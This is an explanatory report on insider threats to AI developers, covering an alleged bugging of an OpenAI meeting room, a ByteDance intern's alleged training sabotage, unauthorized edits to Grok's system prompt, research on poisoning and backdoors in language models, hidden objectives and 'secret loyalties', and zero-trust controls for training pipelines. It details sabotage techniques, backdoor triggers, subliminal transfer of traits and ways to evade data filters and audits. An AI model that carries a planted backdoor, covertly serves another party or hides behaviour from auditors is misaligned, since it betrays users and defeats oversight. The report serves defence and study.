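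Prosecutors cited Alfozan's Saudi contacts when arguing that he might flee. He was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors have not named, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The royal, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, wrote in May that the country needed him more than the US did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take to mean that he agreed. He had also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, Ortutay and Marcelo report in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

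Prosecutors have not committed to a motive. In a filing quoted by Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they wrote that Alfozan may have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. A job offer from abroad is not a crime, and prosecutors would probably need more than the messages to prove that he meant to help a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria, who acquitted Ding of economic espionage for lack of evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state, will also try this case.

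Alfozan had bought one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their newborn son, and prosecutors said he had been days from fleeing. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They also pointed out that he had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

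His wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, prosecutors said that the Saudi government paid for their original tickets and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the airline cancelled the flight. The defence said that this man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and intended to return.

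On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held until trial. Alfozan's lawyers had offered almost all his assets, about $1 million, as security, but the Saudi consulate had offered to help with bail. Tse asked whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled and lost the money.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. On 17 November Chhabria set the trial date after the defence asked for a speedy trial. According to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026), Chhabria was concerned that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors were contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a model made by an OpenAI competitor.

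A week later Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to provide half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He also had to wear an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The defence's motion had said prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

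The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer said Alfozan was complying with every condition and would not flee.

### What the recorder may have captured

For most of the autumn, nobody outside the investigation had reason to think the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. The company and the Justice Department said the contents were encrypted, while the affidavit says only that they "may have been". The files could also have been unreadable because they were damaged or empty.

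The government's motion of 25 November alleges much more. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts, which prosecutors say Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Focal News is a small local outlet, but it quotes the motion directly, including a statement that Alfozan recorded "many meetings" he had no authority to attend.

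If the motion is right that dozens of meetings were recorded, the recorder behind the television probably didn't capture them all. It was in place for about two days, and one room rarely hosts dozens of meetings in that time. Any earlier recordings would have needed another device or another hiding place. OpenAI has said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to put recorders elsewhere in the office.

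To produce sorted transcripts, someone would also have had to move audio off a recorder and process it on another machine. Prosecutors have not publicly identified anyone else who received the material, and an engineer preparing for a new job might collect recordings for his own use. The defence has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The statement does not cover conversations in the conference room, and OpenAI made it six weeks before prosecutors described the recordings.

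### Why a microphone matters when the weights are well guarded

An egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time) slows the copying of a two-terabyte model. An hour of compressed speech takes up about 14 megabytes, so two terabytes could hold almost 16 years of it. A transcript of the same hour is about 9,000 words, which is small enough to email.

A recorder that draws only power from a television also bypasses the company's computers, so software that monitors outgoing network data has no transfer to inspect, and the audit log has no entry. Encrypting the weights and requiring two people to approve an export do not limit what someone can overhear.

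Executives in a meeting may say which of four research approaches worked, and a competitor that learned this could skip three expensive experiments. The RAND workshop participants worried about an insight leaking through an overheard phone call for the same reason. The Justice Department says meetings in the OpenAI room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. A business partner could use some of this in a negotiation, and a foreign ministry could learn what OpenAI hoped to get from a visit and prepare for it.

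Recordings have drawbacks for a thief too. The listener has to find the useful minutes among hours of routine talk, though AI transcription and search have made that much easier. People in meetings use codenames and leave out what everyone present already knows. Executives also tend to talk more about results and plans than about how to reproduce a technique. A recording of them would be most useful to someone who already worked at the company and could fill in the gaps.

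### What an internal AI assistant adds to an insider's reach

The questions about rooms in the affidavit are the clearest public example of an employee allegedly using a company's own AI to prepare an offence. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing, he also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

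When an employee asks a question, an assistant of this kind usually searches the company's documents, calendars and messages, picks out the relevant passages, and writes an answer from them. The company can run every search with that employee's permissions, so that the assistant doesn't reveal files the employee has no right to open.

An AI assistant can help an insider even when permissions work correctly. Most large companies let staff open many files that hardly anyone looks for, such as floor plans, travel notes and shared calendars, each harmless by itself. Before AI assistants, someone who wanted to know where executives met foreign officials had to search several systems or ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. An assistant can combine the same files in seconds, without the insider having to ask a colleague.

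However, the company had kept Alfozan's alleged questions to the assistant, so investigators could quote them. It is less clear whether anyone could have acted on them in August. OpenAI did not answer Gioino's question about whether the prompts had raised an alert before staff found the recorder. Employees often ask about rooms for six people, so an alarm on that question alone would be useless. A series of questions about where executives meet outsiders, from someone who does not organise those meetings, is more unusual. It could still be innocent, since a Saudi engineer might take an ordinary interest in his employer's dealings with Saudi Arabia. A company would do better to prevent most staff from getting executives' calendars and travel plans through the assistant, because that requires no judgement about anyone's motives.

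### Searching a room for microphones

According to public accounts, OpenAI "personnel discovered" the recorder, which could mean a planned search or a lucky find. Companies that want to find such devices hire specialists to sweep their rooms regularly. A sweep combines several methods because each misses some devices.

A radio scan detects devices that are transmitting, so it would miss a recorder that only stores sound on a card and could miss one that transmits only when its owner connects to it. A non-linear junction detector sends out a radio signal and picks up the distorted echo that electronic components return, even when they are switched off. It works well on a wall or a chair but poorly on a television, which is full of such components. The most reliable way to find a device in a USB port is to compare the back of the television with a photograph of how it should look.

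If a company sweeps for hidden recorders once a week, one installed at a random time will record for three and a half days on average before the next sweep. An insider who knows the schedule can remove it beforehand. Irregular sweeps and a quick check just before an important meeting reduce this risk.

A company can also make a room harder to bug. It can disable or cover spare USB ports, remove equipment nobody needs, and have participants leave phones and laptops outside, since either can record as well as a hidden microphone. A rule about who may reserve a room does not stop someone from walking in when it is empty, but a badge lock does, or at least records whose badge opened the door. That record can be wrong about who entered, as when staff at Google scanned badges for one another. A corridor camera facing the door would help to check it without filming the meetings.

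### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

Some former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery of a recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

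The main complaint was that each employee could read too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Many software companies work this way because engineers can reuse one another's code and fix a shared fault once for everyone. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search that much code, so any such protection is gone.

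OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Employees worried that a determined person could find crucial information there. Such notes may put algorithmic insights at greater risk than the code does, because a reader can learn from one paragraph what was tried and why it worked.

OpenAI disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor all the critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The complaints and OpenAI's response could both be true if the complaints mostly describe earlier years, but outsiders cannot tell when each restriction began. The five sources are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. Still, OpenAI did not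 deny that it had a monorepo or that many people could read it.

OpenAI had begun working on its internal security before anyone found the recorder. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said that in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. A reassignment that large suggests that management thought there was a lot to fix, but only one person described it.

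### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. On this view, executives understand the risk and accept it. Restricting access causes delays that everyone notices, while a theft may go undetected for years. An engineer who has to request access to a colleague's code may wait a day for an answer, and a researcher who cannot read about another team's failed experiment may repeat it.

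OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, responded that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The recorder case partly supports her, because staff found the device within about two days and OpenAI soon had a suspect. But if investigators do have dozens of earlier recordings, the programme failed to detect them for weeks or longer.

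DePue's argument also assumes that a company keeps the lead it gains by moving fast. If OpenAI gained two months on its rivals by leaving its research notes open to all staff, one employee could erase that lead by passing the notes to a rival. Taking a quarter of the production engineers off other work must have slowed some products, so by August OpenAI seems to have accepted some loss of speed. Putting the most sensitive projects in separate repositories slows work less, because it affects only the people who work on those projects or want to learn from them. But this requires someone to recognise which ideas will matter while they are still rough notes that half the company can read.

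## Tampering from inside: ByteDance's training runs and xAI's system prompt

An insider who tampers with a model, unlike one who copies it or records a meeting, may leave the company using an altered version. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with its training runs. In 2025 xAI twice blamed employees for unapproved changes to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. There is no public evidence that anyone had bribed or threatened the people involved, but the cases show how much an insider could change on someone else's behalf.

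### The failed training runs at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a Peking University student, was an intern on ByteDance's commercial technology team until the company dismissed him in August 2024. In an internal notice that November, ByteDance said he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research project's training (Shenzhen Daily, *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award*, 2024). The company attributed the tampering to his frustration over how the team allocated resources. The scarcest resource for a team that trains models is usually GPU time.

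Tian gave his account on a Chinese podcast in October 2026. He said a new intern had been taking other people's GPUs and stopping their jobs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. So he said he had GPT write a program to stop or stall that intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days. He accepts that this was wrong, but rejects the word "poisoning" and says he never touched anyone else's experiments.

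On the day the podcast came out, former colleagues published much more serious accusations. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), five people put their names to them, including the lead author on the image generation project LlamaGen and two joint lead authors on the video project Goku. Reporters for 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked up three of the witnesses and found that their work histories fitted the story, so they were probably there, but this does not verify their technical evidence. 虎嗅网 reported that Tian had not publicly answered the details by 15 October.

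The colleagues say the trouble began in March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance's notice suggests. LlamaGen relied on a published language model to turn captions into numbers, and someone had added noise to the weights of the copy in a shared folder. Training kept failing until the project's author downloaded a fresh copy, according to 凤凰网. From April, ByteDance gave more computing power to Goku, and Goku's runs began to fail too. The loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, suddenly jumped at times. Jobs stopped without explanation, and the same code worked one time and failed the next. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until 30 July, when the colleagues say they caught Tian in the act.

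### Why the faults looked like ordinary bugs

Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults. The loss can also jump because of a bad batch of data or a rounding error. An engineer whose job stalls therefore has good reason to suspect faulty hardware long before sabotage by a colleague.

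The changes that Tian's colleagues describe would have produced the same symptoms. In each step of training, the software measures the model's error on some examples and works out how to adjust the weights to reduce it. The colleagues say they found files in Tian's directory that reversed the direction of the adjustment, so that training made the model worse. Another file doubled the size of each adjustment while the log kept showing normal values. Another made one machine occasionally skip its synchronization with the others, which left the whole job waiting.

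Engineers usually trace such a fault by replaying the run. The software shuffles the training data using a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same order. The colleagues say Tian replaced the fixed seed with the current time, so no two runs matched and nobody could reproduce the failure.

*Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report from December 2024, alleges that Tian altered the copy of PyTorch installed in his colleagues' containers, the packaged software environments in which their jobs ran. Git, which tracked changes to the team's code, did not cover those files, so his colleagues could not have found the alleged changes by comparing their own code with the previous week's version. The named colleagues add that his scripts used administrator rights to replace the files and then restored their original dates.

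The unsigned report also alleges that Tian attended the debugging meetings and changed his code in response to what he heard. If so, anyone who proposed a test in those meetings helped him avoid it. A company that suspects deliberate interference could assign the investigation to two or three people from another team and avoid discussing their methods in general meetings.

### The disputed loss and the lawsuit

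Rumours in October 2024 put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said the intern had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models, according to Rogelberg (2024) in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The company also denied any effect on the project itself, according to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. This denial is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's complaint about wasted resources in a notice a few weeks later. ByteDance had a commercial reason to play the matter down, and colleagues who had lost months of work had reason to be angry. No independent investigator appears to have published an examination of the logs.

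ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. An unnamed company source cited in South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* said the company sued because he kept denying any wrongdoing. A company insider told Shenzhen Daily that Tian had blamed another intern and gone to the police about defamation. Tian now says he never told the company he had done nothing wrong, only that he was not the villain described in the rumours, DoNews reports.

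The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg's reading of the judgment, as reported in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, ByteDance's claim would pay for 1,000 GPUs for about 23 days, and the award would pay for them for a day and a half. ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026. An award for breach of contract does not by itself confirm the colleagues' list of alterations. It is also a weak deterrent, since investors have put nearly $30 million into the AI company Tian founded afterwards.

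Huxiu points to two weaknesses in Tian's explanation. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, so a protest against GPU hoarding would not explain an attack on it in March. This objection only applies if Tian caused the LlamaGen fault, which he denies. A stalled job also keeps its GPUs, so stalling it frees none for anyone else. That objection applies even to what he admits, though some of the jobs he says he interrupted may have stopped completely and released their GPUs.

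An industry insider told Yicai that ByteDance lacked permission isolation, which stops one team member's access rights from extending to another's work. A shared folder that was read-only for most staff would have protected LlamaGen's weights. If an intern really could use administrator rights on machines running colleagues' jobs, he had far more access than his own research needed.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

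Changing a system prompt takes far less skill than the alterations alleged at ByteDance. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who then led its engineering, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. He said the employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

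The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the xAI statement that Gizmodo quotes. Someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers people on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that Grok then replied to dozens of posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else.

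Grok seems to have returned to normal by the following day, so the change was live for about a day at most. Users noticed it quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

xAI already reviewed changes to the prompt, but said this process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not explain how. An employee could have edited the live prompt directly, used an administrator's right to skip the review, or persuaded a reviewer to approve it without reading it. Stricter permissions would fix the first two problems but not the third.

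xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, Cheddar reported. The Decoder (2025) confirms that prompts appeared there. But outsiders cannot check whether the published prompt is the one that xAI's servers are using. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, warned that the publication might prove to be "transparency theater" and called for audit trails of the chatbot's outputs as well.

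Nobody outside xAI has established who made either change or why. The company did not name the employee behind the May edit, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so some commentators doubted that a rogue employee was responsible, but no evidence has emerged that he ordered the change. Grok's explanations are not reliable evidence, because a chatbot can invent a plausible reason for its behaviour.

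### How little an insider has to change

An insider can tamper with a system prompt by adding a sentence or two, but anyone who reads the prompt can see them. Poisoned training data is harder to notice because no one can read trillions of words. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

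*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

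The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the poison made up about one token in 620,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The team found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also held during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), where the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

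The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. A spy would want something more useful, such as a model that adds a subtle security flaw only to government software. The model would have to recognise the right situation and write a flaw that reviewers miss, and it might need many more than 250 examples to learn both. The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data, the German trigger gradually weakened. The older Sleeper Agents paper found that planted behaviour lasted better in larger models, but its researchers had not planted it during the initial training.

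The largest model tested was also small by current standards. In their policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the figure of 250 documents to a model with 5 trillion parameters, almost 400 times as large. The trend across the four sizes tested makes it plausible that the figure holds at that scale, but nobody has published a test of it.

If the trend holds, a briber could ask for very little. One engineer can add 250 files to a dataset in minutes, and might believe a recruiter who said the files were a harmless test. An insider can find out how the filters work or add the files after filtering, while an outsider who posts poisoned text on the web has to hope that the developer collects it and the filters miss it. Insiders can also reach the smaller private datasets used in later training, which Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet less carefully than text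 from the web.

### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears in the model's input. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a "secret loyalty," where a model covertly pursues someone else's interests in many different situations without needing a trigger. For example, it might give slightly worse advice to a rival's customers, or write weaker code for one country's ministries, while performing well in every test.

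No deployed model is publicly known to have a secret loyalty. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report, they thought models did not yet have the awareness and planning ability that a secret loyalty would require, but expected them to gain both soon. Models have improved considerably since then. The report is mainly a threat analysis, with little direct evidence about how hard a secret loyalty would be to plant.

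They consider states the most likely attackers. They consider insiders moderately likely, because prosecution deters insiders but legitimate access gives them a better chance of success. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A rule that two people must approve a change is much weaker if one of them can fire the other.

Two recent experiments suggest that reading the training data may not reveal what someone has planted in it. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, researchers poisoned a fine-tuning dataset and asked a language model to pick out the poisoned examples. The model failed even when they told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would cause.

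In the other experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a reviewer searching for either would have found nothing. The model had combined the examples with what it had already learned about the films.

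Developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which could pass on a planted behaviour. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model with some trait produced data that appeared unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data acquired it. This worked only when both models came from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model wrote each piece of training text. If investigators later found that a model had been compromised, they could trace the text it had written and the models trained on that text.

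### Checking data and software against a signed list

No company appears to have published how often it catches tampering in real training runs. The available figures come from calculations and from models that researchers altered themselves.

The simplest check uses a signed list of hashes, like the one for outside packages, that covers every file in the dataset and the training software. Before each run, a program compares the files with the list and blocks the run if any file's hash differs from the list or is missing from it. If the list is intact and the program performs the check correctly, this catches practically every change made after the list was signed.

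If the colleagues' account of events at ByteDance is right, this check would have found both the altered language model and the altered PyTorch files, because restoring a file's old date does not restore its old hash. An engineer could have checked the shared copy of the weights against the publisher's hash in minutes. But the engineers first had to think of checking software they had not written, so the check needs to run automatically.

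The list cannot reveal anything that was already in the data when someone signed it, so a company also needs to filter the data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. In their example of a very large model, that is only about 0.0003% of the training text. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker needs to plant only 25,000. Real filters also discard good text by mistake, and making them stricter can leave the model less capable.

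These figures are based on the assumption that the filter catches the attacker's documents as often as other poisoned documents. An insider who has read the filter's code can write documents to evade it, or weaken the filter itself. Banerjee and Aarne suggest detecting a weakened filter by adding known bad samples and checking that it still catches them. They also propose dividing knowledge of the filtering stages among several teams, though they concede this could make the filters worse.

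### Rerunning part of the training

Reruns can detect interference with the training process. An auditor takes a saved checkpoint, loads clean copies of the software and the recorded data, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the two differ by more than normal rounding error, someone or something changed the original run. The auditor has to build the software environment from scratch, because at ByteDance, for example, a rerun in the same containers would have used the same altered PyTorch files.

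Small differences between runs are normal, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The differences can grow over thousands of steps until a rerun no longer matches the original, even without tampering. Engineers can force the chips to use a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research into exactly repeatable training runs, which outside auditors could check.

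Storage and computing power are a problem too. If a model takes up two terabytes and trains for 100,000 steps, saving it after every step would fill 200,000 terabytes. Saving it every thousand steps would take 200 terabytes and divide the run into 100 segments. Rerunning all of them would double the computation, so a company might rerun five chosen at random. If someone had tampered with one segment, the auditors would have a 5% chance of picking it. With 20 altered segments, the chance of picking at least one would be about 68%.

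Even a perfect rerun would not reveal the 250 poisoned documents if they were in the recorded dataset, because the auditor would train on the same data and get the same model.

### Auditing the finished model

A company can also audit the model after training, most simply by asking it many questions and looking for suspicious answers. This works fairly well for detecting a constant bias, such as favouring one government, because the bias appears whenever someone asks about the subject.

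Backdoors are much harder to find this way. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take over 30 years. A close guess does not help much either. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the models behaved normally when they were given a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger.

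Auditors do better when they can examine the model's weights and internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple detectors on the internal activity of their sleeper agent models. The detectors rated a response to the trigger as more suspicious than a normal one over 99% of the time. But the researchers knew that each model had a backdoor, and their method of planting it may have made it unusually easy to see. Their test also needed examples of the model responding to the trigger, which an auditor may not have until someone uses the trigger.

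In a 2025 Anthropic exercise that was closer to a real investigation, researchers gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a concealed objective. The three teams that could study the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a company checking its own product usually doesn't know this.

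Someone paid to plant a behaviour in a model can run the same audits before handing the model over, if they know what the auditors will look for. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping some controls even after a model has passed every test, because it might still be compromised. These include limiting what the model can do alone, running it in an isolated environment and having people review its most sensitive work. But if a model has learned to add subtle flaws to code, the reviewers have to be good enough to spot them, and a company that relies on the model for most of its code may have few people with the time to look.

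## Zero-trust access for a model pipeline, step by step

A signed list of files protects a training run only if the person who wants to change a file cannot also sign a new list. Zero trust applies the same idea to every request for data, code or computing power, which must pass a check that the requester does not control. Google has published detailed accounts of how it does this for its services. These accounts do not cover model training, but applying the same controls to an imaginary training job makes it easier to see what an insider could still do at each step.

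### Google's checks on people and on code

Google began redesigning how staff reach its internal applications after the Operation Aurora hacking campaign of 2009, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. The resulting system, BeyondCorp, treats the office network as no safer than the public internet. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" for such designs, and NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* later described a general version.

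BeyondCorp checks employees and their devices. A second system, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), checks the software that runs in Google's data centres, where a program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. Google needs both because an employee who cannot open a file might write a program to open it and run that program on a server with wider access. In November 2025, Google's Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented BAB as the company's way of verifying its code.

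Adopting zero trust takes a lot of work. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), written for US defence systems, divides the job into 91 activities.

### The request and the decision

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a company's newest model on 50,000 coding problems. The job has to read the model's weights and the dataset, use 500 GPUs for a day and save new checkpoints. The researcher submits the request from a company laptop.

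In NIST's design, a policy engine decides whether to allow the request, and an enforcement point in front of the resource carries out the decision. The engine checks who is asking, which device they are using, what they want to access and whether the request fits their usual behaviour. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another, so the weights, the dataset and the GPUs each need a separate decision.

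Google's version depends on an inventory of devices, which combines data from more than 15 sources and takes in about three million changes a day, according to *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016). Software uses the inventory to place each device in a trust tier. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, working management software and the latest security updates. Every resource has a minimum tier, so a laptop that lacks a critical update may be able to reach only the service that repairs it. Each device also has a cryptographic certificate. If someone copies it to another computer, the system detects that the other details don't match and lowers the trust tier.

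These checks block a thief who has the researcher's password but no company laptop, and an engineer whose role does not include the model. They miss a researcher who has a good reason to use the model and also plans to steal it, and they would have missed Linwei Ding. The engine can confirm that the project exists and that the researcher belongs to it, but it cannot check what the researcher intends.

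### A credential that expires

If the engine approves the request, the researcher receives a temporary credential. In Google's version, called "access on demand", staff who are eligible for a powerful role hold it only temporarily. A colleague has to approve each membership, which typically lasts less than a day.

Suppose the researcher needs the weights for 20 eight-hour sessions a year. Temporary access lets the account open them for 160 of the year's 8,760 hours, or less than 2% of the time, while permanent access would let it open them at any time. Someone who steals the login between sessions has to request access and get past the approver. People who have moved to another project lose their access even if nobody remembers to remove it. But an insider can wait for the next legitimate session.

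Google also limits what staff can do during a session. Most cannot open a command line on a production machine, which would let them run anything. They send commands to a "safe proxy", a program that runs only the commands its rules allow. A request to show how much memory a job is using can run immediately, while a command to delete files may need a colleague's approval. An AI developer could also require approval to copy a checkpoint. The proxy records every command, including the ones it refuses.

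### Reviewed and signed code

The job also needs a training program. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, at least one engineer other than the author has to approve most changes to the company's code. A build system then turns the code into a program on isolated machines outside the control of the employee who requested the build. The system also produces a signed provenance statement, which lists the source code, the outside components, the build settings and the hash of the finished program.

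When someone submits the job, Borg compares the statement with the service owners' policy. If the program came from unreviewed code, Borg does not start it, even if the person submitting it has permission to run jobs. A job must pass this check before it receives the cryptographic credentials it needs to read data. Settings also go through review, so an insider cannot quietly redirect an approved program's output to a different folder.

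Colleagues at ByteDance say an intern replaced files inside the containers that ran their jobs. Google's system would have made that much harder, because each container starts from a signed image and most staff have no command-line access to edit it. A flaw the reviewer misses will still get through with a valid signature. Google also says it often lacks the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

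Google has put the main ideas of BAB into an open specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Its build levels describe how hard it is to forge a program's provenance. At level 1, the provenance only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, so the programmer cannot simply write false provenance. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing key. A malicious program can meet level 3, because the build levels do not measure whether the code is safe.

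Many companies run their jobs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that does much the same work as Borg. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, explains that by default Kubernetes does not check who built or signed a program. Block wrote an add-on that verifies the signatures before anything runs.

Google says that human review before deployment does not suit "iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses other controls for this research code, which it does not describe. The exception is understandable, since a researcher may change a training script 20 times in a day and throw most of the versions away, but the researchers it covers also handle unreleased models.

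A company could let unreviewed code run on small models and public data, but require review for any job that reads its best weights. Google already separates its machines similarly. Code that has not passed BAB and is not running in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) may run only on development machines, and the services that control identity and access run on dedicated machines.

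### A checked dataset

Before training starts, the job checks the 50,000 coding problems against their signed list of hashes. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and security agencies from three allied countries, also recommends that anyone who revises a dataset sign the new version, and that the company keep the history in a ledger that people can add to but not edit.

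Under these rules, an insider who adds 250 poisoned documents has to do so under their own name or steal a colleague's key. Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to approve changes to a dataset. They suggest storing data on write-once drives, with further copies in other locations.

None of these steps removes poison that was in the data before someone signed it, but investigators can use the signature to trace a suspicious model back to the dataset and the person who signed it.

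### A key for a verified machine

The company encrypts the model's weights, so a storage administrator who copies the file cannot use it. The training job needs the decryption key. A key server should release the key only to a machine running approved software, and the server needs evidence of this that the machine's own administrator cannot fake.

That evidence comes from a measured boot, which Google uses on its production machines. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of system software before running it and records the result in a protected chip, which can then sign the record. In a process called remote attestation, a key server requests the signed record and checks it. The server includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can reply with an old record from before the machine was altered.

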